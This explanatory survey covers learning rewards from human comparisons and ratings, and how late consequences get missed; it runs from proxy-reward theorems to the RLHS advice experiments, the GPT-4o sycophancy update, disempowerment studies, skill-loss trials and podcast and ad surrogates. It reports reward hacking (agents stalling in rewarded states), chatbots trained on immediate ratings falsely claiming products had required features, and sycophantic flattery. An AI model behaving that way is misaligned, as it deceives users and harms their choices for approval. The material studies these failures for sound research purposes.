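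With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The table compares the true reward with a proxy that gives 1 at the intermediate state and the reward that would be learned from people who judge by bootstrapped return.

| | True reward | Proxy | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
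| Intermediate state | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Average per step, full cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average per step, staying at the intermediate state | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

Under the proxy, staying earns 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for the full cycle. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the intermediate state has this effect.

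The paper's first theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward $r$ with the value function of the best policy, $V^*$:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*.$$

The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, and $\beta$ measures the degree of mixing. However small the minimum degree of mixing is, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For $\beta = 0.1$, the proof requires $M$ above 900 and $\varepsilon$ below about 0.033, but the harm can occur at a much smaller $M$. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, a proxy with $\beta$ just over 0.06 is enough to cause it.

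The second theorem gives conditions under which human answers can produce such a proxy. Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return and compare pairs of single moves that begin in the same state, while the learner assumes they judge by partial return and gives each state a reward. If the comparisons link all the states and the number of answers is unlimited, the learned reward equals the people's value function up to a constant. By the third theorem, an agent trained on that reward in the three-state example gets an average of −1 whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 1.01 here. This harm occurs even though the people know exactly how good each state is.

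The theorems about harm apply only to this example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. It predicts similar problems where high-reward states are hard to revisit but an agent can easily stay in promising states that have little reward of their own. Something like this happened in an earlier experiment with learned rewards in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

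The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, and then for longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices might credit each short success. Since a cured patient needs no more sessions, the system could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise than by finishing the treatment.

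### When the mistake does no harm

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give a more favourable account. If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return recovers the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. An agent that treats it as a reward gets at most 0, which it achieves by always taking the best action, so the set of best policies stays the same whatever discount factor the agent uses. Learning is also faster, because the advantage is the true reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential.

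In the three-state example, staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. This is consistent with the theorems. When each action has only one possible result, comparisons between single moves from the same state fit the advantage and the value function equally well, but the second theorem's learner assigns reward only to states, so it cannot learn the advantage. The agent can then collect a state's expected benefit again on every step it stays there. If the reward is assigned to actions and is 0 for the best one, the agent gains nothing by waiting.

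A reward learned from limited data will only approximate the advantage, and small errors can add up along a loop that returns to the same state. If any loop has a positive total, a far-sighted agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with simply taking the action it scores highest. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the two methods performed differently in only 75, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

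One recommendation is to extend the comparisons with zero-reward steps after the end of the task, which brings the best score in each state closer to 0. Choosing the highest-scoring action directly avoids the problem of loops, but it assumes that people judged by regret.

Their account also makes sense of a common practice in chatbot training. Developers often learn a reward from comparisons of single replies and then train the model with what amounts to a discount factor of zero. This would ignore every later effect on the conversation if people judged only immediate reward, but if they judge by regret, a reply's score already includes the later effects they foresee.

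### Separating ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward $r$ and the person's expectations $V$ together, then training the agent on $r$ alone. The two can be told apart because $r$ counts at every step of a clip and $V$ only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same state, the expectations cancel and the person's choice between them depends on the rewards inside the clips.

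One clip of the machine could show a hard run followed by a gentle one, and another could show two gentle runs with a bill already outstanding at the start. If both clips end with one bill due on the same date, the first scores 2 more, whatever the person thinks that bill will cost. Other pairs of clips that both end with no bills outstanding can show that a bill costs 5 when it arrives. None of these clips has to last from the hard run to its bill.

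Their main theorem assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants over an unlimited future. It also assumes that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after the first clip to the one they imagine after the second. They may be wrong about these futures, but they must believe that no clip permanently changes how often each state occurs. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ explains all the person's choices between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair expresses what the person wants.

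The table shows when each method recovers a suitable reward from unlimited answers. The middle row assumes that the agent knows how the environment works.

| How people judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
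| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Suppose a supervisor dislikes repair bills but wrongly believes that hard running doesn't cause them, and so prefers clips of hard runs. A learner that assumes these choices reflect regret, and correctly models hard running as a cause of the bills, must infer that the supervisor likes hard runs enough to accept the bills. A learner that assumes the choices reflect bootstrapped return can find the true reward of +2 for a hard run and −5 for a bill. An agent that optimizes this reward with a correct model of the link will run the machine gently, which goes against the supervisor's stated choices but gives the supervisor what they want.

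Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach one corner, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. Even with only 25 states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger expectations about the future slowed learning considerably, which would matter when a large cost comes late. Comparing clips that ended in the same state reduced the problem.

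Real people may be harder to model than these simulated ones, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* warns that separating reward from expected value perfectly may be too difficult. In its three-state example, even a small amount of expected value left in the reward would keep the agent from its goal.

Successful separation also has a drawback for an agent with a short horizon, because it moves the repair bill back to the date when it arrives. With a delay of 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent trained on the separated reward runs the machine hard, while an agent trained on the advantage, which charges the bill at the time of the run, runs it gently.

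## Human ratings given before the consequences are known

People who compare recordings of a machine may misjudge its repair costs, but the machine does not act to influence their beliefs about those costs. A chatbot can influence what its rater expects to happen, because the rater has just read what it wrote. A rating given at that point, before the consequences are known, is a foresight rating. A hindsight rating is given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

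### Ratings that the assistant can influence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define both kinds of rating mathematically. A user talks to an AI assistant until step $k$ and then acts on the advice for $N$ steps. With $a^H_t$ for the user's action, the user's utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t).$$

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ be the utility to expect if someone in that state of mind acts in a world whose true state is $s$. The foresight value averages over the user's own beliefs about the world, $b(\cdot\mid z)$:

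$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\bigl[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\bigr].$$

The hindsight value averages over the estimate of a world model, $P^W$, which has not seen the conversation:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\bigl[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\bigr].$$

The user's state of mind $z$ affects both values because it determines what the user does next. It also affects the foresight value by determining how well the user expects things to go, and the assistant can raise that expectation without improving the outcome.

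Suppose an assistant advises the owner of the machine. If it tells the truth about repair bills, the owner runs the machine gently and the advice is worth 0. If it denies that running the machine hard causes repair bills, the owner runs it hard, expecting to gain 2 but ending up with a net loss of 3. The false advice therefore gets a foresight rating of 2 and a hindsight rating of −3, while the true advice gets 0 on both. Training on foresight ratings reinforces the false advice, even if nobody wanted a deceptive assistant and the owner rated it sincerely.

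### Three advice tasks

To test this argument, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, such as three televisions. Each option had a price and eight features, which could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all this information, but the customer had to ask for it. The customer required one particular feature, sometimes also wanted the lowest price, and finally chose one option or none.

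Choosing nothing gave a utility of 0, and choosing an option without the required feature gave −1. The utility of a suitable option was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions had the required 8K resolution, at \$1,438 and \$1,860, the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one scored 0.77.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 other scenarios for testing. In the foresight version, the simulated customer judged the service straight after the conversation. In the main hindsight version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the chosen item had the required feature before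 judging the service.

The researchers trained some chatbots with PPO on a reward learned from the comparisons. They trained others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to fit the comparisons without learning a separate reward. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
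| PPO, foresight ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, foresight ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on foresight ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The chatbots had learned to say that unsuitable products met the requirement. When one customer wanted the cheapest 8K television, the chatbot recommended a \$1,010 set and claimed it was 8K, though its resolution was unspecified. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B.

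PPO with foresight ratings did significantly more damage than DPO. PPO generates new replies throughout training and reinforces those that get a high learned reward, so it has more chances to find false claims that please the customer.

Training on shopping also changed how Llama-3-8B behaved on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, its question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after foresight training and 58% after hindsight training. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after foresight training and 50% after hindsight training. The model refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 58% after foresight training and 71% after hindsight training.

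### Human customers

The earlier raters were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. The researchers assigned each person one shopping scenario and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, received answers that the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

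| | Trained on foresight ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differ, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of stores, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer on every pair.

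This is good evidence that people cannot rate advice well before they know whether it was true. It is weaker evidence about long delays, because participants had nothing of their own at stake and learned the outcome within a five-minute study. The cause of the outcome was also obvious, whereas a machine's owner might receive a bill months later and not connect it with the advice.

### When the simulation is wrong or too short

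The third row of the first table shows that the simulator need not be very good. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but hindsight from its simulations still raised utility from −0.71 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that simulation errors do less harm than errors in a user's expectations, because what the assistant tells the user cannot make the simulation errors worse.

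In the machine example, that argument holds only if the simulator shows enough of the bills. Suppose it shows a bill after a share $m$ of hard runs. Advice to run hard then gets an average hindsight rating of $2-5m$. If the simulator misses half the bills, the rating is −0.5, still below the 0 for honest advice. If it misses two thirds, the rating is +0.33, and training favours the false advice again. The assistant cannot cause the simulator to miss more bills, but training will still steer it towards any advice that the simulator overrates.

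Simulated customers can introduce errors too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than people did, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated how often agents succeeded with Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Neither paper tested hindsight training, but a simulated customer who complains too little could make bad advice look harmless.

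A simulated outcome can also omit information the rater needs. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The suitable models cost \$950 and \$770, but a chatbot trained on partial hindsight presented the \$950 one as the only choice. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. The simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper model, so the customer had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating. Oracle hindsight, which gives the rater all the outcome information, aligned satisfaction with utility in the shopping task.

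If the simulation stops before a loss arrives, hindsight is no better than foresight. For a machine whose bills take ten steps, a rater who sees only the first nine will still score the hard run at +2. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting the simulation off after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

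where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Under the logistic model of comparisons, the rater's choices therefore approach those of someone who sees the whole future as $N$ grows. The machine's rewards span a range of 7, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound falls below 1 only after about 650 steps. That is a worst case, and ten steps would be enough if the designer knew when the bill was due. The bound also applies to discounted utility, so it treats losses far beyond the cut-off as unimportant from the start.

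The shopping simulator only had to determine whether an item had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture the consequences of advice in processes with many stages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

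OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

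A small change in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make flattery raise a model's total reward. Suppose a flattering reply lowers the main signal by 1 and raises the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by 2. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.1. At 40%, it raises the total by 0.2.

The tests before launch did not stop the update. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its offline tests generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings.

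OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure this.

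The OpenAI case shows that users' approval can push a widely used model in a direction its developer does not want, and that more approval data will not necessarily reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence about late costs, because the behaviour was visible in the replies and OpenAI noticed it within days. The company did not report what happened to people who followed the bad advice. It also did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

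### Ratings of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to measuring the later consequences. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They distinguish three forms: a conversation may leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each form.

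To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges, and a larger model graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human grader's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

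Consequences appeared in some transcripts. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not fit their values. Typically they had sent a message the assistant drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice will not return to the same conversation to say so.

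Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own.

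One would expect that difference if ratings fall only once people recognise the harm. But the comparison partly guarantees the result, because the researchers identified many of the harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not determine why, and the people who gave ratings may have changed as well as the models.

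Training does not necessarily favour the replies that people rate highly, because developers usually combine ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a reward learned from comparisons, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to pick the best from larger and larger groups of replies. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured them.

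So this preference model did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but training on it would not have reduced the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave different grades to apparently equivalent replies.

### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

Several researchers have concluded that developers should change what they train for. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think through a problem with them or act as a coach who challenges them.

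The main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it every few days for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. No rating of a single reply will reflect that effect.

Three kinds of training signal have been proposed. The one that takes the least effort scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. The second takes more effort and trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, which depends on early measures being good predictors. The third takes the most effort and compares whole conversations by their results, such as how much the user regrets a decision weeks later. Only the third is a true hindsight rating, and it requires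 developers to ask users later how things turned out.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). They also draw a warning from the history of recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites. When companies found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many switched to "long-term value". They usually measured this by whether people kept coming back, but people can keep returning to a habit-forming product that does them no good. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could run into the same problem.

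The most serious practical objection is that long-term effects are hard to measure. Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and repeated surveys are slow and hard to scale up. An assistant is also only one of many influences on a person's life. To detect a change in well-being of a twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group under the usual statistical standards. Even then, it would show only which version of the assistant was better, not which replies made the difference. Follow-ups also intrude on privacy, and people who answer them may differ from those who do not. Anderson and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, used first to evaluate models and later to train them if the measures prove valid. They reply to critics that developers already train on engagement and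 approval, that this also affects people's lives in the long run, and that nobody checks how.

The other main objection is paternalism. People disagree about what a good life is, and an assistant trained to improve someone's life has to favour some answer. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether to turn the mode on, see a short reason whenever the assistant disagrees with them, and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Making the mode optional also limits how much good it can do, since users who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to turn it on.

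The machine's owner already wants to avoid repair bills, so an assistant that warns about them is not being paternalistic. The only difficulty is finding out what the bills will be. Paternalism becomes a problem when a user knows the later consequences and still prefers the immediate benefit.

### Does AI help leave people less able to cope alone?

Lost skill is among the late costs these proposals cite most often, and researchers can test for it directly by giving some people an AI assistant, taking it away and seeing how everyone performs without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In each, half had access to GPT-5 during practice, and then everyone answered three more questions without help.

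| Experiment | Correct without help, after using AI | Correct without help, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying. The second experiment screened participants with a test before practice instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped questions was no longer statistically significant.

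In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may be due to differences between the people as well as how they used it.

Liu and colleagues caution that participants practised for only minutes and were tested immediately afterwards. Losing the assistant without warning may simply have put them off, and they might have recovered by the next day. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also concludes that such trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill. It describes an observational study of colonoscopy at several centres, in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. That study covers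 a longer period, but it had no random assignment, so other changes could explain the drop.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial that found the same pattern. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without access, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm.

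Other trials have found no loss, or a gain, in how people perform without AI help afterward. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's results in a game while they had it. In later rounds without it, they averaged 0.25 more discs per game than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were more accurate afterwards, even when they worked alone. In the second experiment, novices who had used AI on earlier cases also did better on later cases without it. In the first experiment, however, novices trained with AI tended to make the same mistakes as one another, which makes a second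 opinion less useful.

He and colleagues suggest that the kind of help explains the conflicting results. An assistant that gives a finished answer lets people skip the thinking, while one that shows which features of a scan point to cancer can teach them what to look for. The trials also differ in many other ways, including tasks, participants and length of use, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

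None of these results shows that users prefer the kind of help that harms them. To show that, a trial would have to collect ratings during practice and compare them with later test scores. The results also show that simulated hindsight would be hard to apply here, because a simulator that predicted a loss of skill whenever AI helped with a task would have been right about the school mathematics but wrong about the CT scans.

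## Early signals that predict late outcomes

Trials that wait for a change in skill or well-being can take months, and the agent cannot learn from an outcome until it arrives. A designer who has no reliable simulator can instead reward a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the late outcome. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of blood pressure, which clinical trials use as an early sign of whether a treatment will prevent heart attacks.

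### When a surrogate is valid

Let $A$ be the action, $S$ the early measures, $Y$ the late outcome and $X$ whatever was known before the action. The surrogate is valid if

$$P(Y \mid S, A, X) = P(Y \mid S, X).$$

If the action affects the late outcome $Y$ only through the early measures $S$, knowing the action doesn't improve the forecast once $S$ is known. The designer can then fit a forecast of $Y$ from $S$ and $X$ to old records and use it as a reward as soon as $S$ arrives. $X$ must also include anything that influenced both the action and the outcome, such as hot weather. Maystre and colleagues compare the condition on $S$ to the one on the state in a Markov decision process, since $S$ must contain everything about the action that matters later.

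Suppose each hard run of a machine raises a wear gauge by one unit, and past records show repair bills of 5 per unit. If the designer subtracts 5 from the reward for each unit the gauge rises, the reward includes the full repair bill at the time of the run.

The same gauge could mislead if it measured only the bearings. Suppose a hard run causes 1 in bearing repairs and 4 in gearbox repairs. The old records still show bills of 5 per unit on the gauge, so the forecast looks perfect, even though the gauge doesn't measure most of the damage. If the agent learns to oil the bearings before a hard run, the reading doesn't change, but the owners still pay 4 for gearbox repairs. The agent then earns 2 more reward than it would for a gentle run, while the owners lose 2.

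### Podcasts that people return to

Spotify, the audio streaming service, used to rank podcast recommendations by the chance that a user would start listening. But the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with. Maystre and colleagues multiplied that chance by a forecast of later listening:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{first listen} \mid \text{recommendation}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days}).$$

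Return days are the days in roughly the next two months when the user listens to the show again. The forecast used data from people who had discovered the show anywhere in the app, including through search, so it relied on the assumption that how someone finds a show doesn't affect how often they return. This is the validity condition with the first listen as the surrogate.

In the first randomised test, each user got one recommendation on a home-screen banner, and the researchers followed the results for 60 days. Among users for whom the competing methods did not all pick the same show, the new score raised minutes spent listening to the recommended show by 81% and active days by 32%, although fewer of these users started listening. The forecasts matched the outcomes almost exactly, which supports the assumption for this banner.

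A nine-week test then changed the ranking of a whole row of recommendations. Total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%, and 5.4% more users found a show they kept listening to. The 1.7% is smaller than the 81% partly because it covers all podcast listening, so any listening that the recommended shows displaced is subtracted from the gain. The gain built up over many weeks, so an early measurement would have understated it.

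### Updating the forecast as evidence arrives

This method could not evaluate a new show until 60 days after people had discovered it. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, shortened the wait by using each day's listening as it came in. They recorded each listener as a row $z$ of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day after the first listen. Older shows supplied the average row $\mu$, the covariance $\Sigma$ between days across shows, and the covariance $V$ of individual listeners around their show's average. After the first $\ell$ days of one listener's row, the forecast for the show becomes

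$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{:,\ell}\,(\Sigma_{\ell,\ell}+V_{\ell,\ell})^{-1}(z_{\ell}-\mu_{\ell}),$$

where the subscript $\ell$ picks out those first days. The last bracket is the surprise in the days observed so far. The terms before it turn that surprise into a revision of all 59 days, including those still to come. The sum of $\mu'$ is the forecast of return days, and the uncertainty around it shrinks with every update.

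Consider a simplified example of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose listeners to the average show have 1 return day each in the first week and 3.5 in total. Across shows, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the first-week average and 1.5 for the total, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Individual listeners' first-week return days have a variance of 1. The first listeners to a new show average 1.5 return days in their first week.

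| Listeners observed for a week | Forecast of return days | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 0.90 |

One week of data cannot bring the uncertainty below 0.9, however many listeners the show attracts, so reducing it further requires more days. In Spotify's data, covering 400 shows and 8.77 million listener records, eight days of data explained half of the variance between shows and a month explained 95%, assuming enough listeners.

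McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations from 200 shows. One learner judged shows only by whether listeners came back the day after discovering them. It did about as well as the new method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. A second learner waited for complete records and chose poorly for the first 60 days. The new method came closer than either to matching an ideal learner that received every complete record immediately.

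*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, proves a bound on the average loss from recommending the wrong shows. Before any complete records exist, the bound is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, apart from a small rounding term. In the example, a week of data from 1,000 listeners per show would cut the bound by 39%. The method did no better than waiting when the researchers replaced the patterns learned from older shows with an uninformative starting point. The benefit therefore depends on new shows behaving like old ones, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the learned patterns are accurate.

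The randomised test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. The control group received Maystre's ranking, which gave recent shows a default forecast until 60-day records existed. For recently released shows, the new method raised discoveries per recommendation seen by nearly 30%. It also raised 60-day listening minutes and active days for these shows by more than 50%. Across all shows in the row, active days rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, while discoveries fell slightly.

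This is strong evidence that early signals can stand in for a late benefit, because the researchers measured the actual 60-day outcomes. But those outcomes cover only listening, so they would not show any harm to listeners that didn't change their listening.

### The late cost of advertising

Evidence on late costs comes from advertising, where an extra ad earns money at once and users react over months. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break revenue into four factors:

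$$\text{revenue} = \text{visits} \times \frac{\text{ads shown}}{\text{visit}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad shown}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{click}}.$$

Showing more ads per visit raises revenue immediately, but visits and the click rate may fall later. If ads per visit rise by 10%, and visits and the click rate eventually fall by 5% and 6%, the initial 10% gain in revenue becomes a loss of about 2%.

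*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether its search users learn to ignore ads. The lasting change was small compared with the immediate effect of showing different ads, which also varied with the seasons and with other updates. So Google showed two groups of users different ads for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking came from what users had learned. An engineer could test two machines the same way, running one hard and one gently for months and then both gently for a day.

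Each day, Google also showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones. It compared them with users who had seen the new ads throughout, to isolate the effect of long exposure and track it as it developed. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves.

Google then built models that predicted this lasting change from early measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the important measures were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google added the predictions to the objective it used to judge changes. In 2011 it altered its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and it later halved the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years. Google estimated that this reduction would raise revenue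 in the long run, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017). Each data point for the models required a study of about three months, and the effects of changes to the page's interface proved much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads.

The internet radio service Pandora ran a longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. Huang, Reiley and Riabov first described it in 2018, and *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners. Each of nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break, and kept the same schedule for 21 months. In practice, the busiest schedule played 84% more ads per hour than the lightest.

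A 1% increase in ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.07% at the end, and the effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. By the last month, each extra ad per hour had cut listening by 2.1%. A designer who used a one-month test to set a penalty for each ad would have counted only about a third of the listening eventually lost.

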